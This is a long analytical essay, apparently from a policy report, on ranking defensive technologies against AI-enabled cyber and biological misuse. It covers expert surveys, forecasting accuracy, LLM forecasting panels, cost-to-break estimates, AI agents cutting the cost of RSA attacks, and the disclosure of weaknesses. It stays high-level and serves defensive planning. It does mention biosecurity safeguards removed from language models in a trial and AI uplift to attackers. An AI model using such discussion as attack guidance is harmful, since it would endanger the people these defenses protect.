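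A more basic problem in ranking future defenses is finding questions to test the experts on. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts the two main fields, cybersecurity and biology. Cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of breach reports and flaw databases, so organizers could easily test them on last year's incidents. Sophisticated modern biological attacks have been too rare to leave a comparable record. Organizers would have to test biologists on something else, such as natural outbreaks or laboratory experiments, and hope that the skill carries over.

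### Choosing between two at a time

Many people who cannot say how much harm a technology would prevent can still say which of two would prevent more. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns such choices into a ranking. It gives every option a strength s, and the probability that an expert prefers option i to option j is

P(i over j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A computer finds the strengths that best fit the experts' choices. Suppose 15 of 20 experts prefer translating old code to the flaw finder, 15 prefer the flaw finder to AI protein design, and 18 prefer translating old code to AI protein design. Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 fit these choices exactly, because 9/(9+3) and 3/(3+1) are both 75% and 9/(9+1) is 90%. Forty proposals would make 780 pairs, but the experts need to judge only some of them, as long as the comparisons link every proposal to the rest.

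Strength reflects how consistently experts prefer one option, so a strength of 9 doesn't mean three times as much harm prevented as a strength of 3. If all 20 experts agreed that one air filter was very slightly better than another, the formula would make its strength infinitely higher. The ranking also doesn't show whether the top technology does any good, unless the organizers add "fund nothing" to the list of options. Most experts expect a technology that ranks below "fund nothing" to do harm.

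The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that all the experts judge on the same scale. If some have criminals in mind and others hostile states, 12 of 20 might prefer technology A to B, 12 might prefer B to C, and 12 might prefer C to A. The formula would then give all three technologies the same strength and predict a 10–10 split on each pair. An evaluator can detect this by comparing the predicted choices with the real ones, and can often avoid it by specifying the type of attacker in the question.

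### What cybersecurity experts expect

Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI and security specialists and published the results in the third version of *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*. They emailed colleagues and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 129 people who opened it, 34 finished, and 35 answered the question about how AI will affect "the overall balance between attackers and defenders". The scale ran from 0 (only attackers benefit) to 100 (only defenders benefit), with 50 meaning that both benefit equally.

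| Time frame | Mean score | Standard deviation | Reported advantage to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 34.2 | 25.3 | 31.7% |
| 5 years | 43.6 | 21.2 | 12.8% |
| 10 years | 49.8 | 26.0 | 0.46% |

The percentages in the last column appear to be the distance from 50 as a share of 50, since (50 − 43.6) / 50 is 12.8%. A figure of 31.7% does not mean that attacks will be 31.7% more common or more successful.

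The respondents also disagreed about which side will have the advantage in ten years. The standard deviation was 26, so many of them must have expected a large advantage for one side or the other, and these opposing forecasts cancelled out in the average. Even for the next two years, when the average clearly favored attackers, about 29% of respondents expected defenders to gain more. One of them argued that AI can spread the easier parts of security, the parts that most attacks exploit. The five-year figure is weak evidence of any advantage, because even a random sample of 35 would have a margin of error of about seven points, enough to include 50. This sample was far from random, and 22 of the 43 people who stated their experience in cybersecurity had three years or less.

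The survey's ratings of individual defensive steps come closer to a ranking. On a five-point scale of how much AI would help each step, respondents gave detecting attacks 3.8, testing systems in advance 3.7 and deploying fixes 3.1. But a funder might reasonably reverse this order. If slow patching is what holds defenders back, as Lohn suggests, a small improvement there could prevent more harm than a large improvement in finding flaws.

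*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) addresses a much narrower question, about a scenario in which a criminal group sends deceptive emails to a large American company, installs malware and steals data or money. It divides the scenario into six quantities: the number of groups, the attempts per group, three probabilities of success and the damage. Multiplying these gives one row of the harm formula.

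The organizers asked experts about only one of the six, the chance that the group succeeds in creating and deploying malware. The experts looked at five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a test of AI models. The fastest human teams had needed between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with a language model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. The organizers told the experts that the chance without a model was 25%.

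Eleven people accepted the invitation, and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The average estimate was 30–35% with the models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The experts worked in two groups with identical materials, and Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the groups' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points, more than the whole improvement the experts attributed to the models of the time. The 25% figure the experts were given probably also biased their answers toward it. Nobody estimated what the same models would do for the company's defenders, so the result cannot show which side gains more.

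### What biosecurity experts expect

Disagreement in biology has been even wider. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) reports a Delphi study in which about sixty experts estimated the chance of a large-scale biological attack within ten years. Their answers covered almost the whole range from 0 to 100%, with a mean of a little under 60%. Few of the experts held a view close to that mean, and a funder would make very different choices depending on which experts were right. The ten years have passed without a known attack of that kind.

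Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gave experts a more precise event, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. They questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. A summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median expert's answers:

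- 0.3% a year as the baseline
- 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting
- 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza
- 0.4% in that same influenza scenario, if AI companies also protect their models against misuse and the law makes DNA-synthesis companies screen customers and orders.

The last two answers come close to an estimate of differential defensive benefit. The safeguards lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, or at least 850 expected deaths a year, and remove about nine-tenths of the increase caused by AI. However, the estimate covers the safeguards as a package, so a funder can't use it to decide whether to back protection of the models or screening of DNA orders first.

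A median also doesn't show how far apart the experts are. In a later survey by the same institute, using a similar definition of an outbreak, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reports a more encouraging result. He broke an attack by a lone individual or very small group into six parameters, such as how many people have the skills and how many of those would try, and estimated that advanced AI help could raise the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, but their agreement with him is not independent because they were reviewing his report and filling in his model. Their 90% range for the lower figure was also wide, from 0.01% to 1%.

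These experts judged a whole field, a single attack scenario or a package of safeguards, and none of them ranked a list of technologies. An organizer could adapt the same procedures to produce a ranking by describing each technology, its users and its form of release, then asking experts for the expected harm with and without it. This would be a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used an IDEA study with nine cybersecurity experts, and a single model of ransomware attacks on small companies required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. At that rate, forty technologies would require 2,000 sets from each expert.

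### Checking the forecasts against a trial

Forecasts on one important question about biology can be compared with an experimental result. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from mid-2025, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

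| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual rates correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit from the models. But it suggests that most forecasters expected far too large a benefit. The 30 biosecurity experts fell between the superforecasters and the 17 virologists.

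Parry and colleagues conclude that people with a strong forecasting record did better than those with expert knowledge, though they warn that the differences are noisy. But the virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how well novices would do, with or without the models. Their median forecasts for those two cases differ by 10 percentage points, compared with 8 for the superforecasters, so the two groups were about equally wrong about how much the models would help. This uplift matters more than the success rates for judging which side a technology favors, so an organizer who used this trial to weight experts should score their predictions of the uplift.

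The range of answers became much narrower after respondents saw the result, although by then they had also seen one another's forecasts. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

### Too slow about AI

By contrast, forecasters have underestimated what AI models can do. Most participants in the 2025 biorisk study did not expect AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

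Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

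Todd predicted faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems.

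Some forecasts were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts were about right on FrontierMath and fairly close on tests of programming and computer use. But the median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, the test Murray and colleagues had used to describe the hacking ability of future models. A funder who trusted such forecasts would therefore have prepared for more capable attackers too late.

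Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Together with the laboratory trial, this suggests that forecasters have tended to underestimate how soon models will pass difficult tests, but not how much the models will then affect the world. The evidence is thin, because it covers less than two years and only one laboratory trial, but it is a good reason to ask about timing and effects separately. Experts can estimate how much harm a tool would cause or prevent once AI reaches a stated level of ability, as Murray and colleagues asked them to, and the funder can keep updating its estimate of when AI will reach that level.

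Superforecasters should not get more weight on every question, because their forecasts were closest to the result of the laboratory trial but among the furthest from the actual pace of AI progress. Cooke's test questions therefore need to resemble the real ones closely, and an expert may deserve more weight on one part of the harm formula than on another.

### Panels of language models

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could do much of this work instead. They gave one model five roles, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and had it make an estimate with reasons in each role. Another copy of the model summarized the answers without identifying which role gave each one, and the first model then revised its answer in each role. The process takes minutes and costs about a thousandth as much as a human panel.

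Nobody knows the true chance that a future attack will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on numbers they could check. They took published success rates of various AI systems on cybersecurity tasks, hid one number at a time and asked the panel to estimate it. They used three benchmarks and panels built from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The correlation between the estimates and the true values was between 0.87 and 0.95. On Cybench, it fell to around zero or below when they removed the names and descriptions of the AI systems, which suggests that the panels were using that information.

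On BountyBench, which covers finding, exploiting and repairing flaws, much of the panels' accuracy came from the other numbers in the table. Averaging the other systems' results on the same type of task already gave a correlation of 0.79, and the panels reached about 0.82 with all names hidden. With full information they reached 0.92 to 0.94, which is a real improvement. However, filling in a missing number is much easier than estimating the effect of a technology that nobody has deployed.

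Lorenz and Fritz then gave the panels the malware questions from Murray and colleagues. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human group by an average of 5.0 percentage points and Claude's by 12.8, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. This is a weak test, because no panel could have closely matched both groups, and nobody knows which group was right. A panel that matches experts may also repeat their mistakes.

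The five roles are also less independent than five people would be. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced them with five identical superforecaster roles, the estimates moved by only two or three points on average. If the model is wrong about how hospitals install patches, all five roles will probably repeat the error, and their agreement will make the answer look more certain than it is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop of specialists, calls checking such panels against known outcomes a key unsolved problem. It adds that because human groups disagree with each other, it is unclear even what the panels should be compared with.

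The models in these panels are now old, and newer systems forecast very well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. A team of all 274 programs trailed by 12 points, so choosing good forecasters seems to matter for AI panels too.

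Those questions were about events that later did or did not happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting, such as estimating how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the abilities researchers still need to test. A ranking of defenses depends on forecasts of this kind because it compares the harm with a technology to the harm without it. Only one of those two situations will occur, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. Randomized trials like those Moulange proposes for defenders would partly avoid this problem, and an organizer could test how well human experts and language models predict the results.

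## What can estimates of the cost of breaking a defense add?

An evaluator who distrusts forecasts can sometimes pay people to break a prototype instead, and measure its cost-to-break. This is the money, time and skill an attacker needs to defeat it. IARPA asks for this kind of evidence in its question about red-team exercises.

Burglary ratings for safes are a simple example. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing company, rates a safe TL-15 if its staff cannot get through the door in 15 minutes with hand tools, pry bars and portable electric drills. For TL-30, they get 30 minutes and may also use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. TRTL-30 adds cutting torches, and TXTL-60 allows an hour with torches and explosives. Only time spent working on the safe counts. The testers study the manufacturer's drawings beforehand, so a burglar without them would probably take longer.

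The minutes in a safe's rating mean little without the tool set, because a torch may quickly open a safe that resists drills for half an hour. The time and the tools together help an owner decide what to buy. If guards arrive ten minutes after the alarm, a TL-15 safe is probably good enough against a burglar with a drill. The rating doesn't cover a burglar who has learned the combination.

### Prices and points

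Much of the work of attacking software lies in finding a flaw, which an attacker can then use against every copy of the program. In 2002, Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a program's security by the market price of a new flaw. The maker offers a reward and keeps raising it until somebody claims it. If nobody claims it at $20,000 but somebody does at $25,000, at least one person can find a flaw for $25,000 or less, and probably nobody can for under $20,000. By this measure, a rival program whose reward nobody claims until it reaches $100,000 is about four times as hard to break.

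An unclaimed reward is weaker evidence than a claimed one, because perhaps nobody looked for flaws, or those who found them sold them for more to criminals or a spy agency. Each reward also covers only one flaw, while a serious attack may need several. Offering a reward requires a working program that people want to search for flaws, which rules out most early proposals.

Where there is no market, evaluators can add up points. The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, have a table for scoring the "attack potential" that an attack requires. These are some of its levels:

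| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, over six months 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built items 9 |

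Suppose an attack takes an expert a month and requires restricted documents, moderate access and specialized equipment. It scores 4 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 21, which the standard classes as "High" (20 to 24). If an AI assistant lets a merely proficient person do the same in a week, the score falls to 1 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 15, or "Moderate" (14 to 19). A defender could add four points by guarding the documents closely enough that they count as sensitive.

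These points contain value judgments, like the added-up ratings discussed earlier. Going from one month to two adds three points, the same as replacing a proficient attacker with an expert. That equivalence may be about right for a smart card and badly wrong for a virus. Still, the scorer has to describe one particular attack, and another specialist can dispute each entry. AI companies similarly report how many hours experts spent trying to defeat a model's safeguards.

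### From cost to rank

To rank defenses this way, an evaluator estimates the cheapest attack with and without each technology, and divides the difference by what the defense costs:

score = (C with − C without) / price of the defense

C with has to allow for attackers using the technology too, if they could get it.

In an invented example, an attacker can get into a company by spending $20,000 to trick an employee out of a password or $60,000 to find a new flaw in its software. The company could spend $10,000 on physical login keys or $100,000 on translating its old code into a memory-safe language. It could also put $20,000 toward a tool for finding software flaws that attackers will get as well.

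| The company buys | Tricking an employee | Finding a flaw | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Code translation | $20,000 | $300,000 | $20,000 |
| Login keys | $200,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Login keys and code translation | $200,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Login keys and flaw finder | $200,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

The login keys add $40,000 to the attacker's cost, or $4 per dollar spent. Code translation by itself adds nothing, because tricking an employee is still the cheapest way in. Once the company has the keys, translation adds $140,000, or $1.40 per dollar spent, and the flaw finder reduces the attacker's cost by $1.50 per dollar spent. The evaluator therefore has to rank the options for the next purchase given the defenses already in place, and recalculate after each purchase.

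Attacker cost is also only a stand-in for harm. If breaking into this company is worth $50,000 to criminals, the login keys already make the attack unprofitable, so translation prevents no further harm from criminals. Translation could still stop a foreign spy agency that would pay up to $150,000. The evaluator therefore needs to know roughly what each type of attacker would pay, and nobody can learn that by attacking a prototype.

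### Which steps of an attack does AI make cheaper?

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI models in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They think the main danger is that AI will sharply reduce the time, money or skill needed for steps in an attack that used to require a lot. Discovering a new flaw, for example, can take an expert months.

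Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of cyberattacks by repeatedly pricing a fixed basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by pricing the same goods each year. To choose the basket, they studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in attacks and picked seven types of attack, including deceptive emails, malware and attacks on unknown flaws. They divided an attack into seven stages, from scouting the target to stealing or destroying data, and used incident records and experts' estimates of relative cost to identify the bottlenecks, the stages that attackers find hardest. They then tested an AI model on 50 unpublished hacking puzzles that require the skills for those stages.

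The model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50 puzzles, including four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks about staying hidden, 30% of those about writing malware, 11% of those about gathering information and 6% of those about exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They also pointed out that AI safety testers had paid much attention to exploiting flaws and little to staying hidden, where the model did better.

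Success rates alone don't show how much money a model saves an attacker, because some stages of an attack cost more than others. Suppose an expert charges $4,000 to hide an intrusion and $50,000 to exploit a flaw, and an attacker tries a nearly free model first, paying the expert only when it fails. If the model succeeds at hiding 40% of the time, the attacker saves an average of $1,600 on that stage. If it succeeds at exploiting the flaw 6.25% of the time, the attacker saves an average of about $3,100. A funder who looked only at success rates might put tools for detecting hidden intruders first, even though the model saves the attacker more on exploitation. The "cost differential score" that Rodriguez and colleagues propose would have to weight each stage by its cost to show this.

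They also suggest judging a defense by how much of the attacker's cost it restores. This would help with ranking, because a detector and a patching tool would get scores in the same units. But the baseline would need frequent updates. The model they tested was current in early 2025, and by that August, AI systems built to find flaws found most of the ones in a large contest.

### What did a repair cost?

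That contest was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA. Seven teams built systems that search software for flaws and write patches without human help. The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), compared with 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and provided patches for 11.

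DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task and compares this with the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison is too generous, because the $152 in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* is the cost of one successful submission, which could be a patch or just a proof that a flaw exists. The systems spent $359,000 in all, including $82,000 on language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That figure is probably too high, because seven teams were working on the same flaws and some of the money was spent on real flaws. A single repair therefore probably cost between $152 and $8,300, which is still cheap for software that hospitals or water companies depend on.

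The organizers measured what defenders spend, so none of this is a cost-to-break. To find out how much the systems add to an attacker's costs, the organizers could have a red team attack the same programs before and after the repairs. The red team should use the contest systems too, since DARPA arranged for all seven to become free software. The systems failed to patch 20 of the planted flaws but had found 11 of those, so an attacker who ran them could probably find the same 11 cheaply. Patching those 11 would probably raise the attacker's cost more than finding the other nine would.

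The contest also provides little evidence about whether maintainers will accept the patches or users will install them. The presentation lists patches for real flaws in Java programs but none for the six real flaws found in C programs, although the systems did about equally well in the two languages on planted flaws. Six is a small sample, but the difference is a reason to be careful about applying results on planted flaws to real ones.

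### A red team can miss the cheapest attack

If a red team breaks a defense for $50,000, the cheapest attack costs at most $50,000. It could cost far less, because a cleverer team might find a shortcut. If the red team fails, the evaluator learns only that that team did not break the defense with that budget.

This problem is more serious for a ranking than for a single test, because the score subtracts one such estimate from another. Suppose the cheapest attack really costs $40,000 without a new defense and $30,000 with it, because the defense introduces a flaw of its own. A red team that knows the old system well breaks in for $50,000. It then spends $90,000 breaking into the new one because it never finds the flaw. The evaluator records a gain of $40,000, when the true result is a loss of $10,000. Giving the red team time to study the new defense would help, as would hiring a second team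 that specializes in it.

The cost of breaking a defense also depends on who is attacking. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number. Someone without idle processors would have had to rent processors. A list of defenses should therefore give the cost of breaking each one for at least two kinds of attacker, such as a criminal group that rents everything and a state that already owns the computers and employs the experts.

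Deployed systems can also be much weaker than the design that a red team tested. Schneier (2026), a security specialist and blogger, describes research on RSA encryption keys, now in use, that are easy to break because they contain long runs of zeros. An estimate of the cost of breaking a properly made key would not apply to these keys.

### How good were the forecasts for RSA?

RSA is one of the main systems for encrypting data and signing it electronically. A user's public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key. Longer keys take more work to break, so for decades specialists have published forecasts of how long a key must be to stay safe until a given date. These forecasts are estimates of the cost of breaking a defense, and some are now old enough to check.

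Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (1996) estimated that factoring a 1024-bit key would take 300 billion years on a computer that performs a million instructions a second, and that a 2048-bit key would take a billion times longer. The book also estimated that a related method, which works only on numbers of a special form, would need one ten-thousandth of the work for 1024 bits. Schneier made several predictions, although he called making predictions foolish.

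The forecasts that followed differed a lot, depending on what their authors assumed:

- Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, stated all their assumptions explicitly, so a reader who expected faster progress could change one and recalculate.
- Tromer, in a doctoral dissertation, noted that people had put the cost of breaking a 1024-bit key at trillions of dollars because they assumed ordinary computers. Designs for custom-built hardware lowered the estimate significantly.
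- The company RSA Security said in 2003 that 1024-bit keys would probably become crackable between 2006 and 2010 and that 2048-bit keys would be good until 2030, according to a passage quoted in *RSA equivalent key length/strength*, a message on a cryptography mailing list.
- Bos, Kaihara and colleagues (2009), in *On the Security of 1024-bit RSA and 160-bit Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, judged the risk to 1024-bit keys to be small until at least 2014.

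Bos and colleagues were right, though a forecast worded "at least until" is fairly safe. RSA Security seems to have been too pessimistic. *Factorization of a 768-bit RSA modulus* (Kleinjung, Aoki and colleagues, 2010) announced what was then a record, and the public record had reached only 896 bits by late 2026. But we can't score a forecast that a key will be "crackable" unless we know the attacker's budget. Google DeepMind and its partners now estimate that factoring a 1024-bit key would take 500,000 to one million core-years (a core-year is one processor core working for a year). An organization with 300,000 cores to spare could do that in 20 to 40 months. A government may have been able to afford it for some time.

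### A cheaper way around

The 2026 results mostly concern ways to avoid that work. In September, researchers forged a 1024-bit RSA signature without factoring the key, using 1,380 core-years over five months. Schneier describes this as the first real use of a method from 2007. In November, cryptographers at Google DeepMind, the University of California, San Diego and the French institute Inria had two AI agents repeat the attack on the same key. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and finished in under four days, using 391 core-years, according to the Russian news report *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026).

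The 3.5-fold reduction in work came mainly from better code and organization, which a forecaster could reasonably have expected. A much larger reduction came from forging a signature, which serves some of the same purposes as recovering the key. Even at 1,380 core-years, forging took less than a three-hundredth of the estimated work of factoring. Forecasters judged the work of factoring reasonably well, but a key-length forecast based on factoring doesn't cover forging, even though the method was already two years old when Bos and colleagues published their forecast.

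However, the attack is cheaper only under certain conditions. The attacker must first get the target to process about four billion chosen requests. That takes 46 days at 1,000 requests a second and nearly 13 years at ten a second, so limiting the rate of requests is a very cheap defense. The attack also fails if the signing device computes the hash, a short digest of the message, itself. DeepMind's agents worked against a software imitation of a signing device, whereas the September group had used a real one. Antipov adds that an estimated 1,600-fold improvement for a common type of short hash is theoretical, because nobody has run the attack at a realistic size.

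The second November result concerns factoring many keys at once. After preparation that costs about as much as breaking one 1024-bit key, each key would cost about a thirtieth as much to break. Breaking a hundred keys would then cost about 4.3 times as much as breaking one alone (1 + 100/30). Nobody has implemented this either, but *Batch NFS* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014) had already shown that the cost per key falls when an attacker works on many together. An evaluator who considers only the cost of breaking into one hospital could badly overestimate the cost of breaking into a thousand that use the same product.

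Neither result threatens keys of 2048 bits or more, as Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. The long-term forecast for those keys depends partly on quantum computers. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reports that breaking a 2048-bit key was estimated to take a billion qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, in 2012 and 20 million in 2019. Both estimates assume the same hardware quality, so the fifty-fold drop came from better methods alone, before anyone had built a machine large enough to do it.

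Published estimates can also be out of date when only a few people know about a new weakness. In late November 2026, rumors spread that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA, and the German cybersecurity agency began reviewing the claim (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). Anthropic and OpenAI have since restricted access to the cryptographic weaknesses they found, which they say pose no immediate threat. A funder comparing encryption projects this month would have to use public cost estimates without knowing whether those findings affect them.

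Attacks on a candidate defense are most useful while it is still easy to choose another. HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, was competing to become a standard. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with occasional human guidance, found a faster attack on it. HAWK would now need keys twice as long for the same security, which removes many of the reasons for preferring it to the other candidates. The people choosing a standard can move HAWK down their list before millions of devices depend on it.

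## When does defensive research help attackers?

Anthropic published the attack on HAWK, so the people choosing a signature standard could act on it. A new attack on encryption that banks already use would interest thieves at least as much as defenders. Many defensive projects release knowledge about weaknesses along with whatever they build. For example, a team that makes a better baggage scanner may also publish a list of objects that the old scanners miss, and anyone could use that list to get those objects through airports that haven't bought the new scanner.

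An evaluator who scores only the scanner will therefore rank the project too high. The knowledge has its own differential defensive benefit, which is the value of H if the team keeps the list private minus the value of H if the team publishes it. Suppose the scanner prevents $5 million of harm a year and publishing the list adds $7 million of harm a year. The project's total benefit is then minus $2 million a year, but it would be positive if the team showed the list only to airports.

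### Who gains from a publication?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) models when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after an argument about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics drew on computer security to argue that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders need to study a threat to prepare for it. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show how easy this was.

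The model starts with what attackers would have known without the publication. Publishing a method does little harm if they would have discovered it themselves or learned it from other attackers. It also does little harm if they can't use it. Some papers are useless to an attacker without expensive equipment and years of practice, while others contain everything an attacker needs.

Publication therefore helps some attackers much more than others. It matters most to those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these shares of each group could use a method:

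| Attackers | If nobody publishes | If somebody publishes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 0% | 5% | 5 points |
| Criminal groups | 10% | 80% | 70 points |
| Hostile states | 95% | 100% | 5 points |

The form of the release also affects which attackers it helps. Ready-made code mostly helps less skilled attackers, because experts could write it themselves from the paper. A trained AI model helps people who can't afford the computing power to train one.

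Like attackers, defenders gain only from knowledge that is new to them and they can use. They also need a fix that works and a way to get it to everyone at risk. Knowledge meant for defenders can also help attackers, since a detector's design may reveal how to avoid it.

Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the common argument that publishing is harmless because another group will soon publish the same result. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule for a field, because otherwise every laboratory can excuse itself by pointing to the others. It fits a single grant less well. If another group is about to publish a similar paper, refusing the grant prevents almost no harm, and the score should reflect that.

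### Some weaknesses have no patch

Shevlane and Dafoe think the case for publication is strongest for research on software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically.

Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. There is still no vaccine for HIV, so an insight into making a similarly difficult virus could help an attacker long before it led to any protection. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and the only complete fix was to replace the master-key system. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a centrifuge blueprint could help an attacker make material for a bomb but would not help anyone design a better bunker.

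Social manipulation may be the hardest to patch. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. The attack worked because people recognize each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Software might detect the fake, but using it could require monitoring private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. In tests of Grover, an AI system that writes fake news articles, the articles its detector missed were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector was trained on many of them.

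Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their argument is theoretical, and they call it preliminary. The argument also depends on software patches reaching users quickly, which Lohn's point about slow installation puts in doubt.

### Disclosure speeds up repairs and attacks

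*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) estimates that publicly disclosing a software flaw makes vendors 137% more likely to patch it, and that immediate disclosure brings the patch forward by almost 29 days. The estimates are based on combined records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates reports of flaws.

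Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the same research team's data for 2001 to 2003 and questioned the popular belief that publicity makes vendors hurry. A simple plot can mislead, because publicized flaws may differ from privately reported ones. The estimate of 29 days is reliable only if it adjusts well for such differences.

Disclosure also speeds up attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws revealed through full disclosure with those revealed through limited disclosure. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack, made attacks spread faster and let them reach more of the possible targets. According to a course summary from Temple University, the total volume of attacks did not change, because attackers moved on from each flaw sooner.

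Disclosure can speed up both the patch and the first attack, so its effect on defenders depends on the time between the two. Suppose that without disclosure, attacks begin on day 50 and the patch arrives on day 60. With disclosure, the patch arrives on day 31, but attacks begin on day 5. Users are then exposed for 26 days instead of ten, even though the patch took about half as long.

A common compromise is to tell the vendor about a vulnerability first and publish it after a deadline. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models how a public body would set that deadline to minimize the loss to society. The deadline affects both the speed and quality of the patch, so the shortest one isn't necessarily the best.

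Even a patch can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Google's researchers think attackers may now find it easier to do this with AI than to look for unknown flaws, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The researchers counted 141 newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026 (about 18 a month), compared with 127 in all of 2025 (about 11 a month).

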